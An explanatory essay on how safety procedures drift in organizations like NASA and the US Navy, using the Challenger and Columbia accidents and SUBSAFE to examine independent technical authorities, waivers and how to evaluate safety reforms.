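# Independent technical authority and other structural remedies for procedural drift

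## Why safety procedures drift and what a remedy has to change

Organizations that run dangerous systems, such as spacecraft, aircraft, refineries and hospitals, govern the work through written procedures that set limits, prescribe checks and assign approvals. Procedural drift occurs when practice gradually departs from a written safety procedure that formally remains in force. People still sign the forms and hold the reviews, but the work no longer meets the standard the procedure was meant to ensure. A structural remedy changes who decides, who reviews, what the organization measures or how it builds a task, while an appeal to individuals to take more care changes none of these. Most of what researchers know about drift comes from accident investigations in spaceflight, aviation and heavy industry. Developers of artificial intelligence now depend on comparable procedures, such as human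 review of a system's output and outside assessment before release.

### The Challenger O-rings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and the designers expected that hot gas would not touch either one. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how NASA and Thiokol gave up that expectation over about five years.

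A pressure test in 1977 had already shown that the joint opened under load, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Marshall engineers objected in memos in 1978 and 1979. On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised this at the next Flight Readiness Review, the tiered series of meetings where contractors and NASA managers certify a launch. In December 1982, Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as a single point of failure. NASA required a backup, so one week before the next launch, headquarters approved a waiver, which is formal permission to proceed without meeting a requirement.

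When more erosion appeared in February 1984, Thiokol's engineers calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed. That margin of about five percent became the justification for flying with known damage. In January 1985, soot got past the primary rings on the coldest launch to that date (53°F at the joint). Thiokol told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", and by the time its eighteen-page analysis reached the headquarters review, it had shrunk to a single chart with no mention of temperature. That June, engineers opened a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that a primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle and then waived it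 for six flights in a row. No constraint was ever placed on the field joints between the booster's segments, including the joint that failed on Challenger.

On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast in the twenties, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying below 53°F. Marshall officials objected strongly, and Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and reversed the recommendation. Robert Lund, the company's vice president of engineering, explained the reversal to the Presidential Commission: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In every earlier review, the contractor had had to prove that it was ready. The engineers had too little data on cold rings to prove in advance that the rings would fail, so the lack of data was treated as a reason to launch when it should have stopped the launch.

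### Three accounts of drift

The best-known name for this process is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's "normalization of deviance", in which people come to accept a departure from a safety norm because nothing bad has followed. In the archives, Vaughan found that NASA had consistently followed a clear decision procedure. She had suspected misconduct and expected to find calculating managers who broke rules, as she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings did not alarm competent people at the time. A clean flight often followed a damaged one, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some anomalies looked too peculiar to recur, while others recurred so often that engineers took them as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. Because everyone had obeyed the rules, everyone also believed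 that they had done what safety required.

Her account needs one qualification, because Marshall broke a NASA rule that required it to report launch constraints to the next level of management. But for the most part, people followed the procedure while the standard they applied within it shifted.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, described a different route to drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard, although a radar aircraft was on station to control both flights. Standing orders barred all aircraft from the zone until fighters had swept it, but the helicopters had routinely gone in first, and they used a different radio frequency and identification code from the fighters. Each habit made sense to the unit that had it. Snook called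 the process practical drift, the slow uncoupling of local practice from written procedure. It is dangerous because each unit assumes that the others still follow the written procedure, and the mismatch does no harm until they have to work closely together.

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen gave a more general account, in which everyday work has three boundaries, beyond which it costs too much, exhausts the workers or becomes unsafe. Managers press for lower cost and workers look for less effort, which both move practice toward the safety boundary. People notice cost and fatigue daily but seldom notice the safety boundary, especially where defences overlap and one can lapse without visible effect. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, attributes this imbalance to organizations measuring performance over the short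 term but observing safety only indirectly, over the long term.

These accounts are compatible, but they describe drift that has to be detected in different ways. An auditor could have found the Black Hawk crews' habits on any ordinary day by comparing them with the written orders. The same check at NASA would have turned up a signed waiver, because the departure from the rules had been formally approved.

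### Four mechanisms that recur

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) draw four mechanisms from this literature: production pressure, past success read as proof of safety, information lost between departments, and overseers who lose their independence. They cite a systematic review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail that found such dynamics in every sector. Their own three cases all ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they lead to failure.

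Production pressure is the influence of schedule, cost and output goals on safety decisions. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) traces this pressure at NASA to a political bargain. The agency won approval for the shuttle by telling Congress that it would nearly pay for itself, then worked to a budget that assumed a launch rate it never achieved. Managers stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not for ambiguous problems. Pressure alone is not enough to make an organization unsafe, though. Vaughan compares NASA with US air traffic control, which has also been short of money and staff for decades but has largely stayed safe. The comparison covers only two organizations, and controllers handle standardized aircraft, whereas NASA flew an experimental one.

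The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, but that record was weak evidence of safety. A vehicle that fails on average once in 25 flights has about a 38 percent chance of completing 24 in a row (0.96^24). Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Presidential Commission, compared relying on past success to Russian roulette, in which each survival persuades the player that the risk has fallen.

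The Presidential Commission and Vaughan disagree about the role of lost information. The Commission blamed failures of communication, because the officials who ran the top two levels of review did not know about the launch constraint or the six waivers. Vaughan argues that people across the agency knew the O-ring history, and that the problem was how they had learned to interpret it. Senior reviewers depended on the booster project for both data and analysis, so at each review they ratified the project's own conclusion. She calls this structural secrecy because it can occur without anyone hiding anything. The evidence partly supports both explanations. Headquarters received a detailed history of the erosion in August 1985 and let flights continue, but the constraint and the worry about cold never reached top officials. The disagreement matters for the choice of remedy, since a stricter reporting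 rule would address the communication failures, but only a second source of analysis would address the problem Vaughan describes.

The last mechanism is weak oversight by the people whose job is to object. The Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the Challenger launch. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the organization they monitored for money and authority, and could not run their own tests. An outside advisory panel was more independent but inspected infrequently and relied on NASA's engineers to judge which problems were serious. Boeing had a similar problem before the 737 MAX crashes, when its employees performed much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

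### Why more rules and training leave the causes in place

The usual response to an accident is to repair the part, discipline or retrain the person, and add a rule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated NASA's second shuttle loss, warned in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that such corrections create a false belief that the underlying problem is solved. The same managers interpret the new rule under the same schedule, and they can waive it by the same route as the old one. Barkett and colleagues add that normalization works through rule-following, so an organization can comply with every added requirement and continue to drift. Added process can also hide a warning. The Board found that NASA had let independent checks erode in favour of detailed processes that produced masses of data and little communication.

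Training helps only where people do not know the hazard or the correct method. Thiokol's engineers knew the hazard and had described it in writing six months before the Challenger launch.

NASA's changes after 1986 went well beyond token measures. According to Vaughan, it moved or retired the responsible managers, reviewed every critical item, built databases to track anomalies, admitted engineers to all levels of the readiness review and gave astronauts a place in the final decision. Some of these steps were structural. But the new headquarters safety office did not get the direct authority that the Presidential Commission had recommended, safety offices at the NASA centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and later budget decisions by the White House and Congress undid some of the other changes.

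### What a structural remedy can change

The first thing a remedy can change is who decides on technical requirements. Mulloy was responsible for the readiness of the boosters, and he also imposed the launch constraint and waived it. A technical authority would separate those roles. It is a person or office outside the management line responsible for schedule and budget, and no one can set, change or waive a technical requirement without its consent.

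Changing who examines the evidence is separate from changing who has authority, because a decision-maker with full authority can still depend on the project's own account of the facts. Outside reviewers, rotating reviewers and observers of ordinary work have not grown used to the anomaly, but they need access to raw data and the means to test it. Without these, they are likely to produce a nominal review, which takes place and is recorded but has little chance of finding an error or changing a decision.

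The choice of what to measure also contributes to drift. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. The data existed, but no routine required anyone to plot them. NASA's tracking system also followed only anomalies outside previous experience, so it stopped tracking problems that recurred often enough.

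Finally, an organization can rebuild the task so that work cannot continue until someone has completed a required step. Engineers call this a forcing function. In December 1985, before the redesign was finished, Thiokol engineer Brian Russell wrote to his company's project director asking for the O-ring problem to be closed. Four days later the director asked Marshall to close it in its tracking system. Russell testified that he wrote the request "because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed, which Mulloy said was a mistake, so the constraint did not come up at Challenger's own review. A system that required a test of the repaired joint before accepting a closure would have blocked the entry.

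### How to judge whether a remedy worked

Organizations adopt most of these remedies because of a persuasive story, so the ranking below is by quality of evidence, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trial | Chance decides which teams or sites get the remedy | Rarely feasible for whole organizations |
| Comparison with a control group | Researchers follow similar sites with and without the remedy over the same period | The sites may differ in ways nobody recorded |
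| Before-and-after comparison | Researchers compare one site with its own past | Other things change at the same time |
| Case study or accident investigation | Investigators trace causes in detail | Usually starts from a failure and has no comparison |
| Expert opinion | Experienced people judge the remedy | Rests on impressions, which can drift too |

The ranking favours small remedies because they are easier to test. Researchers can randomly assign a checklist to operating rooms, but not an independent safety authority to twenty space agencies, so the lack of a trial does not count against such an authority. The remedies at the bottom of the table carry a real risk. In 1996 NASA's outside safety panel concluded that a cost-saving reorganization of the shuttle program had not created unacceptable risks. In 1999 another review team warned that the program was using past success to justify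 more risk. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later remarked that the panel's passing grades had "proved temporary".

A good study design also needs a usable outcome measure, and accidents are a poor one because they are rare. Suppose a reform halves the chance of losing a vehicle from 1 in 50 flights to 1 in 100. A conventional statistical test would need about 2,300 flights before the reform and as many after it to detect the change reliably, but the shuttle made only 135 in total. Fifty flights in a row without a loss would occur 61 percent of the time with the reform and 36 percent of the time without it, so such a run would be only weak evidence that the reform worked. After Challenger, NASA flew for more than fourteen years before it lost another crew, on Columbia, and by this measure its reforms looked sound throughout that period.

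Compliance records are plentiful, but they show only that someone performed a step, not whether the step could have caught anything. The Presidential Commission found that NASA had followed its review process for Challenger's last flight in the procedural sense, yet several inches of readiness paperwork did not mention the O-ring problem. Measures closer to the remedy's purpose are more informative. They include the detection rate (the share of existing errors that a check finds), the share of waiver requests that an authority refuses, the age of open waivers, and the number of reviews that changed a decision. Their link to accidents is still an assumption, and staff can learn to satisfy them, but these data accumulate in months, while accident data take decades.

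Reforms adopted after an accident can also look more effective than they are. A plant that averages four serious incidents a year might by chance have nine, adopt a new safety program, and return to four the next year. The program would appear to have cut incidents by more than half, although the count would most likely have returned to its average without it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It affects any remedy adopted after an unusually bad period, which is when organizations adopt most remedies. Evaluators can guard against it by using a baseline of many years, or by comparing the plant with others that had an equally bad year and changed nothing. Reporting can bias the count the other way, because a reform that makes people more willing to report trouble can raise the number of recorded incidents even as the work becomes safer.

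## Giving an independent body authority over requirements and waivers

The space shuttle Columbia broke up during re-entry on February 1, 2003, killing all seven people aboard. The physical cause, according to the executive summary reprinted in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke the heat shield on the left wing. On the way down, hot air entered through the breach and melted the wing's aluminum structure. Foam had been striking shuttles for 22 years, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem to fix between flights.

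### What the Board found in 2003

Two shuttle flights before Columbia's last, foam from the external tank hit a booster. At the next Flight Readiness Review, managers restated earlier assessments of foam loss and approved the launch. That flight went well, and nobody raised the strike at Columbia's review. Foam from the same part of the tank then hit Columbia. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the chair of the Mission Management Team, which oversaw shuttles in flight, asked for the reasoning behind the earlier approval and admitted in an e-mail that it was "lousy". Engineers assessing the damage asked for images of the orbiter. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the pictures that could have shown it. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

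Safety staff took part in the damage assessment and the management meetings but were largely silent. The Board traced their silence to how NASA had organized and funded them. As before Challenger, they depended on the program they monitored and could not run their own detailed analyses. A safety officer could either endorse the program's engineering or argue against it in a meeting where the other side almost always had more information.

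After Challenger, NASA set up a headquarters safety office, but it had no direct authority and had not prevented this situation. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called for central funding of NASA's safety staff, but NASA did not adopt it. A 1996 contract then moved much of the responsibility for shuttle safety to a private company, United Space Alliance. NASA cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half and lost much of its in-house expertise. By 2003 programs were buying safety services from the NASA centers, so the safety experts' jobs depended on the managers they checked. At Johnson Space Center, one division chief represented the center, the program and headquarters on safety. He ran the prelaunch safety review for headquarters while advising the program, so he was assessing his own work.

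The waivers also showed how weak the checks had become. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the orbiter and kill its crew, and 3,233 of them, or 77 percent, had waivers. NASA granted a waiver when it could not redesign or replace a part, so the number alone does not prove carelessness, but it does mean that most of these items did not meet the requirements as written. More than 36 percent of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

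### The powers in Recommendation R7.5-1

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's Recommendation R7.5-1 called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority. The authority would write and maintain the technical standards for every shuttle project, and nobody else could waive them. It needs both powers because a program that held either one could avoid a standard by waiving or rewriting it.

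The authority would also be responsible for the hazard reports and failure analyses, track trends, and analyze hazards across the whole vehicle. Since 2001 the shuttle program had required its contractor Boeing to analyze hazards only within each subsystem. Foam comes off the tank and damages the orbiter, so an analysis of either one alone could easily miss the hazard. The Board also found hazard reports that accepted a risk based on "experience from previous flights", the reasoning that had failed with the O-rings.

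To fully control waivers, an independent body must also decide what counts as an anomaly. A program that classifies its own anomalies can leave a problem out of its records without requesting a waiver. NASA, for example, entered a foam strike in its problem database only if someone had declared it an in-flight anomaly, and often nobody did, so the database understated how often foam hit the orbiter.

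The authority would independently verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. In 2002, a task force had suggested a stronger arrangement in which NASA, the contractor and an independent safety function would each hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a flight. The Board considered this imperfect but agreed that an independent function should be able to stop flight preparations. It also thought the technical authority should approve the terms on which NASA would recertify the aging shuttle.

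Finally, NASA headquarters would directly fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. A companion recommendation gave the headquarters safety office its own resources and line authority over the shuttle's safety staff. The Board thus wanted an engineering body to make the decisions and a safety body to do the checking. It required NASA to have a detailed plan for both before the shuttle flew again, but not to have them in place by then. By late October 2003, the chairman of the House Science Committee thought NASA's first ideas fell well short, according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

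### SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program

The Board drew on three organizations, one of which NASA already knew well. NASA (2002) had described the Navy's SUBSAFE program in a joint report with the Navy dated December 20, six weeks before the loss of Columbia.

SUBSAFE began after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gives the Navy's best explanation. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard period, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, provided the tests did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which implies more than 400 bad joints in the submarine. The Navy believes that at least one joint failed and flooded the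 engine room, that salt spray shorted the electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice then blocked the air lines needed to empty the ballast tanks.

SUBSAFE deliberately covers only watertight integrity and the ability to recover from flooding, while other Navy programs deal with fire, weapons and reactors. Engineers draw a certification boundary around the structures and systems that matter for these two purposes, and SUBSAFE rules apply to all work inside it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the requirements were clear and achievable and that the Navy seldom waived them, whereas NASA's were clear but easier to waive. The Navy has revised the rules, however, changing the original criterion 37 times in the first 11 years.

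The Navy will not certify a submarine, however good the work was, without what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms, test results and pressure-test records, signed by the person who did the work. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair must record what they did and sign for it, and the Navy keeps the evidence for the life of the submarine. Under a rule like this, Thiokol could not have closed the O-ring problem by letter.

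Three separate headquarters offices share control. The program manager answers for cost, schedule, delivery and compliance with the safety rules. The technical authority sets the requirements and decides on waivers. It works through "warrant holders", engineers who have formal authority over a defined subject and answer for their decisions. The safety and quality assurance office runs the program and audits the work. When a submarine is ready for certification, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with representatives of the other two offices present, and any of the three can stop the process. The program manager must personally attest that the submarine's condition is satisfactory, and so remains responsible even when the other offices consent.

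Signed records can be wrong, so the Navy also audits. After a submarine is built or has a major overhaul, auditors check a planned sample of the work on it, including installed equipment, in a certification audit. Functional audits examine how shipyards, engineering offices, the fleet and headquarters do their SUBSAFE work, and auditors watch some of that work in progress. Staff also attend annual training on the loss of Thresher, where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing and are reminded that people were dying as it happened.

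Even this program drifted, although its rules, signatures and certification process had been in force for two decades. In 1984 the Navy ordered a full evaluation, and in September 1985 it set up the independent safety and quality assurance office. Audits and a senior review group then found that past success had made people complacent and that some had begun to treat standards as goals. Sullivan does not claim that separating the offices prevents drift. The Navy found the problem in the 1980s through audits, without first losing a submarine.

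### What the submarine losses show

The Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. From the start of SUBSAFE to Sullivan's testimony in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs the program, has since repeated that no certified submarine has ever been lost.

A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in those 40 years, and the probability of seeing one or none is below 1 in 10,000. But the calculation shows only that the loss rate fell, and several other things changed at the same time. The earlier period includes two world wars and a different generation of submarines. A fair comparison would also need losses per submarine per year, and the Navy's figures are only per calendar year.

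A further problem is that the baseline of earlier losses includes collisions. The U.S. Navy's *USS Thresher (SSN 593)* describes four losses from the years between the wars. A steamer rammed the S-51 in 1925, a Coast Guard destroyer rammed the S-4 in 1927, the Squalus flooded in 1939, and the O-9 was crushed in 1941 while below her test depth. Certifying pipes and valves would not have prevented the two collisions. Sullivan excludes Scorpion because the evidence suggests that SUBSAFE would not have saved her, and by the same reasoning the collisions should be excluded too.

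Suppose that newer ships, safer operations and the exclusion of collisions would together have reduced the rate to one loss every 12 years without SUBSAFE. The Navy would then have expected about three losses in 40 years, with about a 15 percent chance of one or none. The record is consistent with a large effect, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE. It is even weaker evidence about the effect of separating the three offices, because the independent safety office did not exist for the first 22 years.

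### Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation

Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion plants, concentrates authority rather than dividing it as SUBSAFE does. By law, its director serves an eight-year term, holds the rank of four-star admiral and has a senior post in the Department of Energy. The director at the time of the 2003 hearings told Congress (Bowman, in *Statement of Admiral F. L. “Skip” Bowman*) that about 380 people worked at headquarters and some 50 reported directly to him. When staff disagreed, they presented both sides to him before he decided. They first worked out which solutions were technically acceptable and only then considered cost and schedule.

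Bowman rejected a segregated safety department that tries to impose its oversight on everyone else, and wanted safety to be part of every engineer's job. His view is the most serious objection to an independent authority, since line managers may take less care if they think safety belongs to another office. Yet Naval Reactors keeps a small group of full-time safety analysts, partly to verify independently that the staff are not "normalizing" threats. Its director is also independent of the fleet, which operates the ships within limits he sets. He does not fully fit the definition of a technical authority, though, because he also buys and builds the plants.

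The Columbia Accident Investigation Board credited Naval Reactors with more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The true rate could still be as high as about one accident in 1,800 reactor-years (the usual 95 percent limit). The record also has no control group, and it reflects reactor design and crew selection as well as organization.

The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research center, independently verifies rockets for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow a rocket from design requirements through launch, run their own analyses and laboratory tests, and send the Air Force a formal letter stating that the vehicle is ready. The Board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with this service failed, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector, and attributed the difference to Aerospace's work. The comparison suggests that the service is worthwhile, but it does not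 isolate the service's effect, because the two groups may have differed in their rockets and spending per flight. The Board also did not give the number of launches behind either figure.

### The UK Military Aviation Authority

Britain created a regulator after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, and all 14 people aboard died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, a document that argues from evidence that a system is safe enough to use. The official inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The review was nominal even though another company, QinetiQ, served as independent adviser.

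The inquiry's leader said in a public statement that the government had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new authority under a three-star officer (Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*). The Military Aviation Authority opened on April 1, 2010. According to the MAA External Audit Panel, the inquiry had asked for a single airworthiness regulator for the three armed services and the defence procurement organization, reporting to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. This arrangement puts the regulator further from the operators than SUBSAFE's offices, which all belong to one Navy command.

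But the government rejected some recommendations, including a proposal that the new authority take over releasing aircraft to service, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (Toy, 2014). The authority could therefore regulate without making the final decision that an aircraft may enter use. Haddon-Cave had also wanted someone to audit the authority, and an outside panel did so in 2012 and 2014, according to the Military Aviation Authority's *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)*. The panel's task was to follow the reforms, not to measure their effect on accidents.

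### The choices in designing an authority

An organization first has to decide whether the authority can refuse or only advise. After Columbia, a NASA team distinguished checks, in which someone else shares in reviewing or making a decision, from balances, which spread authority among several parts of the organization. An adviser provides only a check, and managers under schedule pressure can proceed despite the advice. A veto is stronger but carries the risk Bowman described, that the program will treat approval as a substitute for its own judgment. SUBSAFE reduces this risk by making the program manager attest to the submarine's condition. Letting the authority attach conditions to its approval also helps. After Thresher, the Navy limited how deep each submarine could go until it was recertified, which kept the fleet at sea while acknowledging that it did not yet meet the standard.

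A separate budget stops a program from cutting the authority's funds to punish an unwelcome decision, but it doesn't protect the authority from cuts imposed from above. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and he worried that mandated downsizing would leave too few to support and oversee submarine work.

The Board specified how the authority would be funded but not who would appraise and promote its engineers. This omission could undo the rest of the design, because an engineer who expects to return to the program next year has a reason to avoid offending its managers, even if the program doesn't pay the engineer's salary. Naval Reactors solves this problem for its director with a long fixed term. Below the director, the simplest protection is for senior engineers within the authority to handle appraisals and promotions,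 without input from the programs the authority reviews.

The program also needs a route of appeal, because the authority will sometimes be wrong. Appeals should go to someone senior to both sides, with the objections in writing. Otherwise the program will look for informal ways around a refusal. After NASA's leaders stepped in to resolve a dispute over sending a crew to the International Space Station, Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia inquiry, warned against relying on senior managers to rescue a process that does not work. In remarks reported by SpaceRef, he said that once cost and schedule pressure returned, NASA would need a process that could settle such issues without its leaders stepping in.

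An independent authority works only if it has people who can check the program's analysis. Bowman argued that the government needs much of this expertise in-house to be a demanding customer. NASA's safety staff never tested how much impact the wing's leading edge could withstand, and the Board had to run that test after the accident. Technical skill also takes the longest to rebuild, because a reorganization that restores a reporting line in a day cannot replace engineers who have decades of experience.

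| Choice | Strong version | Weak version | Sign of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can refuse, or approve with conditions | Gives advice that managers may ignore | Almost no request is refused or changed |
| Budget | Comes from above the program | Program buys reviews as a service | Review hours fall when the program is short of money |
| Appraisal and promotion | Senior engineers in the authority decide | Program managers contribute or decide | Reviewers who object leave or stop advancing |
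| Appeal | Written, to someone senior to both sides | Informal, or back to the program manager | Refusals disappear without a recorded reason |
| Expertise | Own engineers, data and tests | Relies on the program's analysis | Reviews repeat the program's charts |

### One waiver request under two designs

Suppose a shipyard has replaced 40 pipe joints in a submarine and cannot find the inspection records for six of them. Reinspecting a joint takes two days, the yard can do only one at a time, and the submarine is due to sail in three days. The program manager asks for a waiver.

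Under a strong authority, the request goes to the engineer with the warrant for piping, who has no responsibility for the sailing date. She asks her staff what would happen if each joint failed. They calculate that a leak at either of two joints could flood the engine room faster than the crew could respond, while a leak at any of the other four would be controllable at shallow depth. She refuses the waiver for the two and grants it for the four, with a depth limit until the yard has inspected them. The program manager thinks this is excessive and considers appealing, but he would have to explain in writing why the two joints are safe, and he has no evidence. The yard inspects those two, and the submarine sails a day late. The safety office confirms that the captain has the depth limit.

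Under a weak authority, the same request goes to a panel that the program manager chairs. The contractor shows a slide stating that no joint of this type has leaked in nine years. The safety representative, whose position the program funds, sees the slide for the first time that morning and has nobody who can calculate a flooding rate. He does not object, and the minutes record his agreement. The panel waives the requirement for inspection records for all joints of this type, with no depth limit or expiry date, and the submarine sails on time. At the next overhaul, the yard cannot find 11 records and cites the waiver, so nobody logs them as an anomaly. An auditor who checked only for the required signatures would pass both files.

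## What became of NASA's technical authority, 2003 to 2026

NASA accepted the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's recommendation for an independent authority over technical requirements, but it never built quite what the Board had described. It had a first version running by early 2005, replaced it within about a year, and has used the second version since.

### The warrant holders

The first version of NASA's technical authority relied on warrant holders, as the Navy's SUBSAFE program does. NASA's Administrator delegated authority over technical requirements to the chief engineer, who delegated parts of it to named engineers. Some warrants covered a system, such as the shuttle's orbiter, its propulsion or its ground operations, while others covered an engineering discipline at every NASA center.

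Each warrant holder set the technical requirements within the limits of the warrant, approved or refused waivers, made sure someone had analyzed the hazards, and took a position at the Flight Readiness Review. None reported to a program manager. Warrant holders and the engineers who helped them charged their time to a pool of agency money, which met the Board's demand for separate funding and meant that a program could not punish a refusal by cutting their hours.

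NASA gave the technical authority less power than the Board had asked for. A warrant holder had the same standing as a program manager only on questions of human safety, and if the two disagreed, either could take the dispute to headquarters. The authority was also what NASA called a virtual organization, whose members stayed at their home centers and relied on "trusted agents", engineers around the agency who collected and analyzed data for them. This arrangement was quick to set up, but it left at most a few dozen people to deal with programs that had thousands of staff.

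### What the reviewers of 2005 found

In July 2003 NASA appointed an outside group to judge whether it had carried out the 15 recommendations the Board wanted completed before the next launch. The Return to Flight Task Group (2005) concluded that NASA had met the intent of 12. The three unmet recommendations all concerned hardware: the tank still shed debris, the orbiter was still vulnerable to it, and no repair method was ready for use in orbit.

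The organizational recommendation was easier to meet because it asked only for a detailed plan. Launch delays had given NASA time to start carrying out the plan, so the group also reviewed the actual changes and found them mixed. It thought the technical authority fit the Board's intent, but noted that people inside NASA still resisted it and that only time would show whether the authority could overcome their resistance. The Board had also wanted the centers' safety offices to report to headquarters. NASA openly declined to do this, and the group sympathized with NASA.

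Seven members of the group thought the scorecard gave too favourable an impression, and they added their own observations to the final report. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, described a program that still treated its requirements as negotiable. At a certification review in February 2005, a senior program manager said that "Items don't have to be certified to fly" and that the program could get waivers for the safety certification if needed. Nobody in the room disagreed, although the speaker was not the most senior person there. When the head of NASA's new engineering and safety center asked for a pause so his staff could examine the computer models of debris damage, the program ignored the request, and limited peer reviews followed only later.

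Crippen and colleagues' most useful example for anyone designing a technical authority concerns the external tank. Critics had often told the shuttle program that it had too many waivers, so it had become reluctant to add more. The tank's certification review left numerous items open. The project announced that it would list them all in a "Verification Limitations Document" and would therefore need no waivers. Crippen and colleagues gave the project some credit for writing the deficiencies down at all. But a technical authority that controls waivers controls only the deviations submitted to it as waiver requests, and the project planned to document its deviations without requesting waivers.

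Schedule pressure also recurred after the loss of Columbia. Before the next launch, NASA moved the target date more than a dozen times, usually to a date only a few months away. Engineers repeatedly told the group that they would have chosen different solutions if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for over two years. For example, on one part of the tank where ice formed, the program chose an easy "drip lip" over a heater, came to doubt that the lip would work, and eventually rolled the shuttle back from the launch pad to install the heater. The program also accepted the risk of ice striking the orbiter's umbilical doors, citing "flight history", meaning that ice had not caused critical damage there before. The seven members called this habit "smugness substituting for knowledge".

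Seven people made these observations at meetings they attended, and they admitted to having the advantage of hindsight. Kestenbaum (2005), in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures*, reported for National Public Radio that Richard Covey, the former astronaut who co-chaired the group, held a more favourable view. Several of the episodes also date from the first weeks of the technical authority or earlier, so they are better evidence of the problems it faced than of how well it worked.

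NASA's Inspector General examined the plan next and published the results in August 2005. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2005), the planned structure carried some risks, including uncertainty about how NASA would integrate engineering standards with safety standards. The auditors made no recommendation about the technical authority because NASA was already revising it. They were firmer about the safety staff, finding that NASA had departed from the Board's explicit intent by not giving headquarters direct funding and authority over the shuttle's safety organization. They asked the chief safety officer to demonstrate that oversight at the centers was independent and could last, and management agreed. This rightly required NASA to prove that the oversight was independent, but it was a weaker safeguard than giving headquarters control of the budget.

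### Moving the authority into the field centers

Michael Griffin became NASA's Administrator in April 2005. After the first return-to-flight mission that summer, he and the agency's chief engineer abolished the warrants and moved technical authority into the existing engineering organizations at the field centers. Each project had its own chief engineer, who answered through the center's engineering directorate to the center director. NASA also appointed Technical Fellows, senior experts who each look after a discipline across the agency, but gave them no technical authority. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* lists three branches in the revised system: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical.

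Griffin explained the logic in an e-mail to NASA executives in April 2006. A program manager has to meet requirements for funding, schedule and safe operation, and may not change any of them. Before a flight, the technical authority certifies that the requirements will support safe operation, the program manager certifies that the program has met them, and the safety organization certifies that the program manager is right. The program's chain of command and the centers' chain of command meet only in the Administrator's office. This division of roles closely resembles the one in the Navy's SUBSAFE program. One large difference is that any of the three SUBSAFE offices can stop the process, while at NASA the Administrator makes the decision, informed by the three certifications.

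| | Board's recommendation, 2003 | Warrant holders, 2005 | Center-based system, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the authority | A separate engineering body | Named engineers across the agency | Engineering, safety and medical officials |
| Source of independence | Headquarters funding, no duty for cost or schedule | Agency pool of money, no program manager as boss | A chain of command through center directors |
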